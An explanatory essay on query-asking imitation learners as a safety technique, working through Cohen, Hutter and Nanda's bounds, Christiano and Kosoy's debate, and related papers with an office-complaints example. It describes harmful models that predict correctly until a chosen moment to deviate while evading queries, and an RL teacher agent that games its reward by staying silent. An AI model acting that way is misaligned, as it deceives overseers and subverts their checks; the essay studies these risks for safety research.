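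Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that a rise in an event's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1 percent should worry us much more than a rise from 1 to 2 percent. People keep devastating events rare, and a demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason to avoid an event she never causes. But with f = 1 percent, their own guarantee allows that rise. An office that takes the argument seriously has to set f by the worst event it wants the guarantee to cover.

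For the complaints, suppose the office wants f = 1 percent and protection even if model 3 is true. Then w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001. If model 3 is true and the employee keeps answering "hold", the imitator stops asking after eight answers, compared with five at α = 0.005. If model 1 is true, the imitator needs roughly 190 answers, spread over about 1,900 complaints, before it drops model 2, compared with about 80 answers at α = 0.005. Both loads fit within the employee's 300 queries a month. The theorem's limit for 10,000 messages is 78 million.

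### The travel-agency numbers

In the travel-agency simulation, everything the recipe needs is known if the prior is known. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't state the prior, but the posterior they print for step 1,000 fits a uniform one. The second client always wants a Michelin star. For that feature, the base-2 logarithms of the weights are 0 for "always", −25.74 for "two times in three" and −69.74 for "one time in three". Forty-four "yes" answers would produce these gaps from equal starting weights. For the other features, the logarithms for "one time in three" and "two times in three" differ by whole numbers, as equal starting weights require.

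So w is 1/531,441, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. The demonstrator has 17 actions, which are the sixteen combinations of four features and doing nothing. The table compares the simulation's α with the α for f = 1 percent, and with the α for f = 1 percent in the best case, where the correct model has nearly all the weight from the start.

| | α as simulated | f = 1% | f = 1%, w close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
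| α | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| Floor on provable risk, α/w | 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| K | 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 6.1 × 10⁸ |
| M, for 32,768 steps | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 870,000 |
| Unlikely-event bound is below 1 only if p is below | e^(−6.2 × 10¹⁹) | e^(−3.3 × 10¹³) | e^(−870,000) |

A limit of 6.2 × 10¹⁹ queries is vacuous for a run of 32,768 steps, in which the simulated imitator made about 487 queries. The KL bound is also vacuous. Each step adds at most 0.14 nats, so the divergence over the run can't exceed about 4,500 nats, and the observed queries suggest a limit of about 487.

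The unlikely-event bound fails for every possible event in the simulation. Even the least likely sequence of requests and recommendations has a probability above e^(−300,000), which is too high to qualify in any of the three columns.

The guarantee for events with p = 0 still holds. The demonstrator never recommends a restaurant without a star to the second client. If the correct model is in the top set, the lowest probability of such a recommendation is 0, so regardless of K, the imitator never makes one unassisted, from the first step on. For the α in the simulation, the chance that it ever makes one unassisted is at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁹. This covers one way of losing a client, but clients also leave if the mixture of restaurants drifts too far from their taste, and the theorems provide no useful number for that risk.

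If each halving of α adds roughly three answers per client, raising α to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ would reduce the load from about 420 answers to about 230. In this task, the smaller α gives a guarantee almost two million times as strong for less than twice as many queries. When the actual load grows this slowly as α shrinks, there is little reason to choose a large f.

The guarantee on how closely the imitator matches the demonstrator's rate of catastrophe has a related weakness. Cohen was 75 percent confident that this weakness comes from the proof technique rather than the algorithm. The simulation is consistent with that, but its task was easy, and an easy task can't show that a worst-case bound is loose.

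### Estimating the prior weight of the truth

Every number in the recipe depends on w, and w is the weight of a model that nobody can point to. If the programmers knew which model was correct, they would have no need to imitate. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general guidance, because the answer depends entirely on the prior. (If the correct model isn't on the list at all, w is zero and no α is small enough.)

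An error in the estimate of w changes the limit on the failure probability by the same factor. If the true w is a tenth of the estimate, the limit is 10f instead of f. If the estimate is a hundred times too high, a supposed 1 percent limit is actually 100 percent, which is no limit.

For a short list like the office's, a designer who trusts the prior can do without the estimate. If each model is true with a probability equal to its prior weight, the average failure probability is at most the sum of weight × α/weight over the models, which is N × α for N models. For three models, α = 1/300 keeps the average failure probability at or below 1 percent. But the limit is higher when an unlikely model is true. If model 3 is true, it is 33 percent at this α.

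With rich sets of models, w becomes extremely small. A standard theoretical choice is to use computer programs as the models and give each a prior weight proportional to 2^(−length), with length in bits. A correct program of a thousand bits then has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda see no clear criterion for choosing one. In the discussion of the 2021 post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that w is below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic human demonstrator.

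Pre-training raises w. If the imitator queries on each of the first N steps, the correct model's weight after those steps replaces w in all the theorems. In the travel-agency run, that weight had risen from two in a million to roughly 0.2 or more by step 1,000, without any special training phase. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, calls this idea "posterization" and uses it to turn enormous error bounds into useful ones. However, corrections there that are only logarithmic in the exponent can become large factors in the bound itself.

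How much pre-training helps depends on when the wrong models are ruled out. In the worst case that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe, each is ruled out on a different step. With a million equally weighted models, ten thousand messages then remove only ten thousand of them. The correct model's weight rises from one in 1,000,000 to one in 990,000, so a month of the employee's full attention lowers K by only 4 percent.

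Christiano and Cohen disagreed about how close reality comes to this. Christiano worried about competent, harmful models that would deviate less than once in any feasible training period, so pre-training wouldn't remove them. The correct model's weight after pre-training would then depend on how its prior weight compares with the total for such harmful models. Christiano thought it would be unsurprising if a correct model took 100 more bits to specify than a harmful one, which alone would leave the correct model with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰.

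Cohen expected the correct model to be simpler than a harmful one. A harmful model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate, so the part that predicts the demonstrator should be a shorter program on its own. Christiano answered that parts of programs are not always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, and the long one may be the accurate model of the demonstrator. Neither persuaded the other, and the size of α for a powerful imitator depends on who is right.

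Even if pre-training works perfectly and brings w close to 1, K is still 36 |A| / f³. For the office, with two actions and f = 1 percent, K is 72 million, so it would take 600 years of messages for the limit on queries to drop below one per message. Pre-training is still worthwhile because it permits a larger α and so fewer actual queries.

### Restraining a reward-maximising agent

The pessimistic imitator has a second use, which requires only the top-set theorem and doesn't depend on the size of K. Developers often train a language model to maximise a reward while penalising its KL divergence from a base policy, usually a model trained to predict human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show why this penalty can fail when the base policy merely predicts a trusted demonstrator.

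KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the agent and the demonstrator can both be close to the base policy while the agent is infinitely far from the demonstrator. For example, suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action, but the base policy gives it a probability of 1 percent. An agent that takes the action 1 percent of the time receives no penalty. After some simple event that has never happened before, a policy with nearly the highest achievable reward can provably have very little KL divergence from an ideal Bayesian predictor, however much training data the predictor has seen.

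They also ran a small experiment in 2024 with the language model Mixtral. An agent playing a teacher earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, and it had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then replied with nothing, and empty replies earned a neutral score. Starting this pattern used most of the budget, and continuing it used almost none. A language model acting as judge preferred the original Mixtral's teaching in 89 percent of comparisons with this agent. With a budget of 10 nats, a behaviour can become more than moderately common only if the base policy gives it a probability of at least about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave like this. They infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them.

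The proposed base policy is the pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability found in the top set. If α < f × w, the same condition as in the recipe, then with probability at least 1 − f the base policy never gives any action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any agent within b nats of this base policy is then also within b nats of the demonstrator, because lowering the probabilities in the denominator of the KL divergence can only raise the divergence. An action that the demonstrator never takes has probability zero under the base policy, so an agent with a finite budget can't take it.

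The drawback is that the agent may be unable to act. When the models disagree, even the demonstrator's own behaviour uses up budget. In the complaints example with α = 0.005 and model 1 true, the base policy gives "send" and "hold" probability 0.1 each. An agent that behaves exactly like the employee uses about 2 nats per complaint and exhausts a budget of 20 nats after ten complaints. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose letting the agent decline to choose and, where a demonstrator is available, ask her. They could not test the proposal because they had no tractable version of the imitator.

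### Weaker dependence on the prior

The 2022 paper invited others to improve its bounds. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* still relies on the original query theorem. The better results since then apply to other agents or add assumptions.

In the discussion of the 2021 post, a commenter proposed a query rule that assumes a deterministic demonstrator with two actions. Let b be a known upper limit on the total prior weight of harmful models. For each action, the predictor adds up the prior weights of the models that support it and fit all answers so far. It acts if one action leads by more than b, or if no remaining model supports the other, and otherwise it queries. Harmful models alone can't produce a lead of more than b. At first, each query eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once about b remains, each query still eliminates at least one model, with a weight of at least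 w. The total is roughly log(1/b) + b/w queries. If harmful models are no more probable than the correct one, the number of queries stays manageable even when w is minute. Christiano accepted the argument for deterministic demonstrators, and guessed that for random ones the second term would become (b/w)².

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a bound that depends only on ln(1/w). For the travel agency's w, ln(1/w) is 13, whereas 1/w is 531,441. For Christiano's guess, ln(1/w) is about 7 × 10¹³, which is still large. The paper's agent maximises reward and can defer to one or more mentors. It considers a huge loss possible, although the real rewards are never negative, so after a run of high rewards it becomes wary of anything new. It hands over to a mentor at random, less and less often over time, and also whenever its predicted value falls below a fixed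 level.

Here w is the prior weight of the correct model of the environment. The agent comes to perform at least about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps, and its own policy doesn't cause a simple, checkable event before a mentor has caused it. The agent doesn't try to match the mentor's action probabilities, so an office that wants its letters handled as the employee would handle them can't substitute this result for the KL theorem. The leading terms of the performance bound also grow as T^(2/3), up to a logarithm.

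Plaut, Zhu and Russell do without the prior. They assume that if the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is almost as safe for a similar input, with a possible loss proportional to the distance between the two. The agent therefore measures distances instead of computing a posterior, but it must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. Under these conditions, both the rate of querying and the agent's total excess risk of catastrophe go to zero as the run gets longer. For the office, this replaces the problem of estimating w with that of finding a similarity measure that places a letter with the wrong attachment far from the same letter with the right one.

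## How few queries any rule can make

The theorems so far give upper limits on querying, which a better rule or a better proof might lower. Some queries would still be needed, because in some cases no rule can safely do without the demonstrator's answers.

### Christiano's hard case

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano described such a case. The imitator has N equally weighted models of a demonstrator who never acts at random, and one of the models is correct. It faces N decisions, each potentially catastrophic. On every decision one model disagrees with all the others, and each time it is a different model. With four models, of which C is correct, the case looks like this:

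| Message | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | send | send | send | send |
| 2 | send | hold | send | send | send |
| 3 | send | send | hold | send | hold |
| 4 | send | send | send | hold | send |

On every message, three models agree and one disagrees. The majority is right about messages 1, 2 and 4, but its reply to message 3 loses the client. Nothing marks message 3 as dangerous in advance, so the imitator has to keep asking until it gets there, when a single answer refutes all the wrong models. If the dangerous message is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, this takes about N/2 queries on average.

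Since w is 1/N here, the query load grows as 1/w. The imitator can safely skip few of these queries. If it plans to follow the majority instead of asking on s of the N decisions, its chance of catastrophe is s/N, so with a thousand models and a tolerated risk of 1 percent it can skip only ten queries. Cohen and colleagues' upper bound, which has a factor of α⁻³, grows somewhat faster, as w^(−4/3) if α is a fixed fraction of w. A better proof could narrow that gap, but the worst-case bound would still grow at least as fast as 1/w.

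*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a closely related problem, the "knows what it knows" model, in which a learner may abstain but may never give a wrong answer. With N candidate rules, a known algorithm abstains at most N − 1 times. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites another algorithm that makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) times. For a million candidates, the limit is 999,999 abstentions with no mistakes, 2,000 with one mistake and 300 with two. Most of the abstentions in the hard case therefore come from allowing no mistakes at all, and an office that can tolerate two wrong replies could learn from a month's budget of answers.

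Christiano also asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + x of the demonstrator's own. He thought the number had to grow at least as fast as 1/x. Cohen doubted that one could do better but had no proof. The hard case makes the figure plausible. The permitted extra risk is x times the demonstrator's risk, so it can't exceed x. With 1/x equally weighted models, each skipped decision adds x to the risk, so the imitator can skip at most one. A requirement of about 1/x queries means on the order of a hundred for x = 1 percent and ten thousand for x = 0.01 percent.

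Very small values of x matter if many imitated decisions contribute to one result. Christiano had in mind a tree of imitated humans working on parts of one question. If each of N imitations may multiply the risk by 1 + x, then x has to be about 1/N to keep the product below e (about 2.72). By the same estimate, the demonstrator would then answer about as many queries as there are imitations.

### Whether real models behave like this

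Cohen accepted the hard case as mathematics but called it preposterous as a description of the real world. His main reason is that real models disagree early and often, so the number of queries is at first logarithmic in 1/w. But if w is below 2^(−10¹⁴), as Christiano guessed, halving the set of models with each answer would still take more than 10¹⁴ queries. To keep the number practical, each answer would have to rule out far more than half of the models, which a paragraph-long answer might well do.

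Christiano replied that the logarithmic phase must end if any harmful models are worth worrying about, because a competent harmful model predicts correctly until its chosen moment to cause harm. He thought if safety depends mostly on this phase, somebody should state the assumption formally and prove what follows from it. Cohen agreed, but feared the formal version would only restate his intuition in symbols.

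From then on, the number of queries depends on how many harmful models remain and when they deviate. One query can expose a harmful model however much weight it has, so what matters is the number of separate deviations. Cohen expected many harmful models to deviate at the same few moments, since some moments offer much more influence than others. Spreading out their deviations would help harmful models as a group by exhausting the demonstrator's patience, but no individual model gains from an early attempt that has no chance of success.

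Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same incentives. If the office will answer a billion queries and there are two billion competent harmful models, then the chance of a query must be at most one half on some of the two billion best opportunities. Deviating when a query is likely is therefore a mistake, because a better opportunity was available. He also argued that there would be plenty of such models. If one harmful model is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, padding it with meaningless bits produces about 2¹⁰⁰ others that are also shorter.

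Cohen answered that the imitator asks whenever a model with enough weight deviates, rather than scheduling its queries in advance. With a small enough α, the models therefore have no opportunity to carry out the harmful act without a query, unless the operators later raise α. This protects the office from the harmful act but doesn't reduce the number of queries. Cohen accepted that because he cared about the long-run share of steps with a query, which a deviation hardly affects if it is postponed for long enough, but an office with a fixed monthly budget has less reason to accept it.

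### Kosoy's margin rule

The previous section's query rule for deterministic demonstrators comes from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. The imitator acts if one action leads by more than b, the upper limit on the harmful models' total prior weight, or if all the models that still fit the answers agree. Otherwise it queries. An action with such a lead would still be ahead without the harmful models, and if the remaining models all agree, the correct one is among them.

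The rule lets the imitator act under surprisingly high uncertainty. With b = 0.001, it sends a message without querying on a split of 0.501 to 0.499, whereas the minimum rule of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda would nearly always query if two models in the top set disagreed completely. Kosoy's imitator may therefore do many things the employee wouldn't do. The rule guarantees only that a predictor without any harmful models would have done the same.

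To count the queries, let m be the total weight of the remaining models. The imitator asks only if the two sides differ by at most b, so each side weighs at least (m − b)/2. The answer eliminates one side and leaves at most (m + b)/2. Each query therefore at least halves the excess of m over b. After about log₂(1/b) queries, m is at most 2b, and halving no longer helps much. From then on, each query still eliminates at least one model, and every model on the list weighs at least w, because Kosoy discards lighter ones at the start. This explains the total given earlier, which is roughly

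log₂(1/b) + b/w

For b = 10⁻³ and w = 10⁻⁶, this gives 10 + 1,000, about 1,010 queries. A stricter count from the same inequality allows at most 1,019. The first twenty queries reduce the weight to just over 0.001, enough for a thousand models, and 999 more refute all of them except the truth. The employee could answer 1,019 queries in three and a half months, whereas 1/w queries would take her almost 280 years. If the harmful models together weigh no more than the truth, twenty queries are enough. If b is 0.1 instead, the limit is about 100,000.

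In Christiano's hard case the harmful models have nearly all the weight, so no lead ever exceeds b, and the imitator asks every time until only the truth is left. The rule gets around the lower bound only by assuming that harmful models are rare, and it needs several other assumptions:

- There are two actions, and both the demonstrator and the models are deterministic.
- The designer knows a lower limit for w and an upper limit for b.
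- Any predictor that uses only harmless models is safe.
- Asking never makes a safe situation unsafe.

Kosoy thought lifting the first assumption was mostly a technical matter. Cohen was less sure, because error probabilities that shrink toward zero can still have an infinite sum. If Christiano's guess of (b/w)² for random demonstrators is right, the thousand queries in the example become a million.

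The third assumption is doubtful because, as Kosoy pointed out in another comment, a sequence of actions can do damage even if each action comes from a harmless model, since the models may differ. For example, one model of the employee would settle a complaint with a refund and another with a replacement, and an imitator that follows the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday gives the client both. Kosoy suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes a long program to specify, even for someone who already has a program for the demonstrator.

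Christiano questioned the fourth assumption, since many systems built this way might all stop and wait for answers at once. He also pointed out that the rule needs extra computation. Training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable model, but this rule has to run every model that might matter, perhaps b/w of them.

The main dispute was whether b/w has a reasonable bound. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The harmful models he worried about describe a world in which somebody simulates the demonstrator's surroundings and plans to falsify one prediction. Kosoy first argued that such a model could be much shorter than the truth only if our laws of physics were strangely easy to compress inside a simulation, and that we would then probably be living in one. Kosoy later withdrew the argument because any model has to specify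 where in its world the imitator's inputs come from. A model that describes a simulation can do so briefly, because the simulators would have picked a place worth attacking.

Kosoy proposed a prior that gives every model a generous allowance for this specification, so that a shorter specification brings no advantage. Christiano was scared of relying on a prior that had to be almost exactly right. Kosoy answered that most flaws in a prior would affect b and w similarly. Neither gave a number that a designer could use, and a thousand queries and 10³⁰ queries both remain possible.

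### When the mentor's policy can be anything

Even without a prior, and so without w, there is a lower limit on the number of queries. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, proves that if the mentor's policy is unrestricted, any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T has a worst-case expected regret that tends to 1. Regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's, so a regret of 1 means that the mentor is certain to succeed and the agent is certain to fail.

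The theorem holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance. It also holds under the similarity assumption described earlier, which says that if the right action for one input is used on another, it is worse than the right action there by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The proof constructs a world that is as hard as this assumption allows.

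1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into S equal sections, and toss a coin in each to decide which of two actions is right there.
2. Let the right action carry no risk. Let the risk of the wrong action be zero at the edges of a section and rise to L/(2S) in the middle. Similar inputs then have similar risks, but an answer in one section reveals nothing about any other.
3. An agent with g queries can learn about at most g sections. In the others it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time.
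4. The number of wrong guesses is proportional to T, and their average risk is proportional to L/S. The chance of survival is therefore about exp(−constant × LT/S).
5. Choose S near √(gT). If g grows more slowly than T, then S grows faster than g, so the agent never asks about most sections. But S also grows more slowly than T, so T/S increases without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero.

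Choosing S = T would not work, because the sections would be so narrow that even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2).

Suppose, using the office's numbers in this world, that L = 1 and there are 10,000 messages, 300 queries and 600 sections. The imitator learns about half of the sections and guesses wrong on about a quarter of all messages, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1/2,400. Its chance of getting through the month is about 35 percent, compared with 100 percent for the employee. If there were 1,000 times as many messages, 100 times as many queries (as there would be if queries grew like T^(2/3)) and 60,000 sections, the imitator's chance would fall to about 0.003 percent.

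This doesn't contradict Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, whose imitator also queries more and more rarely. Their theorems concern a fixed demonstrator with a fixed w, and their bound on the query rate improves as T grows. Here the worst case changes with T, and longer runs have finer patterns. With 600 sections there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible employees, so a uniform prior gives the real one a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸¹.

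The regret and query rate of the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, described earlier, both tend to zero. The theorem does not rule this out because the algorithm restricts the class of policies the mentor might follow, and either of two restrictions is enough.

The first is a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner by choosing each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers. The second is a finite VC dimension together with smooth inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible pattern of actions. Inputs are smooth if each one is drawn from a spread-out distribution that the adversary chooses.

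Suppose the employee holds every invoice above some fixed amount, and the imitator doesn't know the amount. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite if amounts can be arbitrarily precise, because an adversary can always pick an invoice between the largest one the employee is known to send and the smallest one she is known to hold. With smooth inputs, few invoices fall into that shrinking gap. Whether a finite VC dimension suffices against an adversary who picks exact inputs is still open in general.

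Without the similarity assumption, a single departure from the mentor could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no mistakes at all. The paper proves that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension. The 2024 version also left open whether an agent can earn high reward while asking for help less and less often in an environment where its actions have irreversible effects on later situations. Plaut and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can, again under standard learnability assumptions and with knowledge transfer between similar situations.

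### Abstaining when nobody can answer

An imitator could also abstain instead of asking for help. It would then make no queries, but it would lose its source of information. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that is given a policy and chooses on each step whether to follow it or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The agent then sees the resulting reward, with some noise. The policy works well in familiar situations, and the potential loss grows at most in proportion to the distance from them.

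There are two impossibility results about regret, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with making the best choice on every step. First, if very unusual situations are common enough that the average distance from familiar situations is infinite, an agent that always follows its policy on the first step can have infinite expected regret. The agent therefore has to examine the situation before deciding whether to follow its policy. Second, if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no amount of caution helps. Trying the policy once might lose about as much reward as the whole run could earn, but an agent that never tries it can't discover that it would have worked.

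Their algorithm abstains whenever the distance exceeds ln T. Within that distance, it divides the space of situations into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the rewards there show that doing so is harmful. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step tends to zero. The bound on total regret grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) for situations described by n numbers, times a power of ln T. Even with n = 1 and 10,000 messages, the bound is about 39,000, ignoring constants, while an agent that always abstains loses at most 10,000.

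A mentor's answer is valuable because it supplies the missing information at no risk. Liaw and Plaut's agent has to make tolerable mistakes to get information, and it never learns anything about distant situations. It also needs to observe rewards and have a safe way of doing nothing. When a client expects a reply today, the office has neither.

### Live queries or more recordings

If queries are expensive, the office might train the imitator on more of the employee's old correspondence instead. The T²ε bound of Ross and Bagnell seemed to rule this out for long tasks, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the bound is avoidable. They train the imitator to give the whole recorded sequence of actions a high probability. If the demonstrator is deterministic and one of N candidate policies is correct, then with probability 1 − δ the expected loss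 is at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded sequences and R is the most reward that one sequence can earn. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recorded correspondences and 95 percent confidence, the loss is at most 8.5 percent of R, whether a correspondence has 20 messages or 200.

Errors don't compound in this analysis because the imitator and the demonstrator produce identical histories until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and recordings of the demonstrator are enough to estimate it. Foster and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound that applies to live queries, so no interactive method can do better on every problem. Cases where one can do better include imitators that learn a separate policy for every step, and tasks with a revealing situation that the demonstrator never enters but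 an imitator could visit on purpose.

That comparison counts complete sequences, but an employee who answers queries gives one answer at a time. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts single answers. Its learner acts by itself, picks one random step from each run and asks what the expert would have done there. Let μ be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. Live answers then have the better guarantee if each costs well under R/μ times as much as a recorded one. If a correspondence is worth 20 and the employee can always repair a bad reply with a loss of only 1, a live answer is worth several recorded ones. If one bad reply can lose the client, R/μ is about 1 and the advantage disappears.

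An imitator still has reason to ask about irreparable mistakes. The guarantee covers only the policy at the end of training, so it doesn't count mistakes the learner makes along the way. In the office, those mistakes affect real clients, and a query before the reply goes out prevents them.

In Li and Zhang's 2024 experiments on four simulated robot-control tasks, learning from live answers often worked as well as or better than learning from twice as many recorded ones, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Li and Zhang also proposed a way to combine the two sources that suits an office with an archive. The method discards every policy that contradicts the recordings, then uses queries to choose among the rest. They proved that its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source alone.

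These results assume that the imitator can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) instead assumed only that it can represent the demonstrator's value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each action if the demonstrator makes all later choices. This function can be much simpler than her policy, which includes how she chooses between equally good actions. They proved that the imitator can then learn efficiently with live queries but not from recordings alone. Their counterexample has only two candidate value functions and two steps, but the number of recordings needed still grows with the number of possible situations.

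The experiments used four standard control tasks, an expert network with 64 units per layer, and imitators with 2 to 64. With 64 units per layer, imitators that simply copied the expert's actions did well, whether they learned from recordings or live labels. Both versions did worse as the imitators shrank, while the value-based method with live queries performed well even with two units per layer.

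However, the improvement is in reward. In another synthetic task, the value-based imitator of Viano and colleagues soon earned nearly as much as the expert, while the total variation distance between its behaviour and the expert's stayed constant. An office that cares only about results might be satisfied, but a client who expects the same treatment the employee would give could notice the difference.

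## Deterministic, randomised and combined triggers

With a hard cutoff, an imitator asks whenever its uncertainty score crosses a threshold, while with a randomised trigger the score sets the probability of asking. Two imitators with the same models and the same score can behave very differently depending on which trigger they use and what they do when they don't ask.

### One complaint under five rules

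In the complaints example with α = 0.005, all three models are in the top set. Suppose model 3 is true, so the employee would send 10 percent of these replies. The score is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities of sending in the top set, which is 0.8. With a hard cutoff c, the imitator always asks if c is below 0.8 and never asks otherwise. When it never asks, suppose it sends with the posterior average probability, 0.883. A randomised trigger asks with probability 0.8, but doesn't specify what the imitator does with the other 20 percent of complaints.

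| Rule | Share of complaints with a query | Office sends, if model 3 is true | Total variation distance, if model 3 is true | Total variation distance, if model 1 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff below 0.8 | 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff of 0.8 or more, posterior average | 0% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Coin, otherwise posterior average | 80% | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| Coin, otherwise minimum rule | 80% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
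| Coin, otherwise always hold | 80% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Each distance is the probability of not asking times the distance between the imitator's unassisted choices and the employee's. In the third row that is 0.2 × 0.783. In the fourth, the imitator sends half of the replies it handles by itself, so the distance is 0.2 × 0.4. Switching from the average to the minimum rule changes what the imitator does when it doesn't ask, and this roughly halves the distance. Raising the query probability from 0.8 to 0.9 would have about the same effect.

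The choice also affects the guarantees. With the posterior average, the office sends 2.6 times as often as the employee would, which exceeds the minimum rule's limit of 1 + θ, or 1.8. If model 3 gave sending a probability of zero, the minimum rule would never send a complaint reply without asking, while the coin with the posterior average would still send about 9 percent of them that way.

However, the imitator's posterior gives model 1 a probability of 0.9, and when model 1 is true, the average is much closer to the employee than the minimum rule is. Weighted over all three models, the expected distance from the employee is about 0.006 with the average and 0.078 with the minimum rule, thirteen times as much. An office would accept this larger distance only if a wrongly sent reply is far worse than a wrongly held one, or if it distrusts the weights. If holding is always harmless, the rule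 in the last row is even better when model 3 is true.

### What a coin adds

Suppose the office sets a hard cutoff of 0.2 and model 3 is true. If the employee's first answer is "send", model 3 drops out of the top set, as before, and the gap falls to 0.1. The imitator therefore never asks about complaints again and keeps sending 89 percent of the replies. If it instead asked with probability 0.1 on each complaint, it would query again after ten complaints on average, and the answer could bring model 3 back.

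If model 1 is true, the same cutoff saves the roughly 80 queries that the coin rule uses to separate models 1 and 2. But if an imitator with a hard cutoff stops asking when it shouldn't, nothing happens that could make it start again.

Querying with probability θ only partly solves this, because θ is zero whenever the models in the top set agree, and they may all be wrong. The office therefore also needs a minimum query probability, say 1 percent. This produces audit queries, which are random queries on messages that would not otherwise trigger one.

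Known query probabilities also let the office correct for the imitator asking about some kinds of message more often than others. Suppose it asks about 1 percent of 9,000 routine messages and 20 percent of 1,000 complaints. The employee then answers 90 queries about routine messages and 200 about complaints. She disagrees with what the imitator would have done in 2 of the routine cases and 40 of the complaints. The raw error rate is 42 in 290, or 14 percent, which is misleading because complaints are over-represented. Weighting each answer by one over its query probability gives an estimate of 2 × 100 + 40 × 5 = 400 errors in 10,000 messages, or 4 percent. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over the coin tosses. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that this works because the algorithm made the selection itself, so the bias is known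 exactly. Weighting can't correct for a hard cutoff, because messages below it have a query probability of zero and so never get answers.

When the weights are large, the estimate is noisy. One more error among the 90 routine answers would raise the estimate from 4 to 5 percent. At a query probability of 0.1 percent, a single error would count as a thousand errors.

The Bayesian imitator doesn't need weights to update its posterior if the correct model is on its list. Its decision to ask depends on the message and past answers, not on the answer it is about to get, so the selection doesn't distort the evidence an answer provides about the models. If every model is wrong on some messages, weights are needed to favour the model that does best on all the messages the imitator receives, rather than on those it tends to ask about.

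### Asking at a constant rate

The simplest randomised trigger ignores the message and asks with the same probability every time. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, studied a learner that predicts each item in a sequence, learns the right answer only if it asks, and may ask only a limited number of times. They found matching upper and lower bounds for its regret, which is the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best fixed predictor. With N candidate policies, T messages and m queries, the regret is of the order of

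T × √(ln N / m)

With a thousand policies and the office's 300 queries in 10,000 messages, this gives about 1,500 extra errors, ignoring constants. Four times as many queries would halve the extra errors.

The figure is much lower if one of the policies is always right. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that any learner with a regret of at most R(T) when it sees every answer can run on a fraction k/T of the answers with a regret of at most (T/k) × R(k). This requires R to grow at most in proportion to the number of answers, with diminishing increments. A learner that follows the majority of the policies not yet refuted makes at most log₂ N observed mistakes, or about ten for a thousand policies, because each one rules out at least half of those remaining. The office's coin reveals 3 percent of mistakes, so by the same reweighting argument as before, ten observed mistakes correspond to an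 expected total of at most about 330.

In these results the learner commits to a prediction before it can ask, so it can err even on a step with a query. An imitator that hands over the decision does not err on those steps. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) analyses queries that reveal the best action in time to take it. It finds that their benefit is multiplicative, so k queries can save more than k errors. If the learner gets feedback only when it asks, its regret is of the order of T/√k or T²/k², whichever is smaller. The second expression is smaller once k exceeds T^(2/3), which is about 460 for 10,000 messages. With 1,000 queries, the first expression is 316 and the second is 100. The office's 300 queries are below the threshold, so they are too few to benefit.

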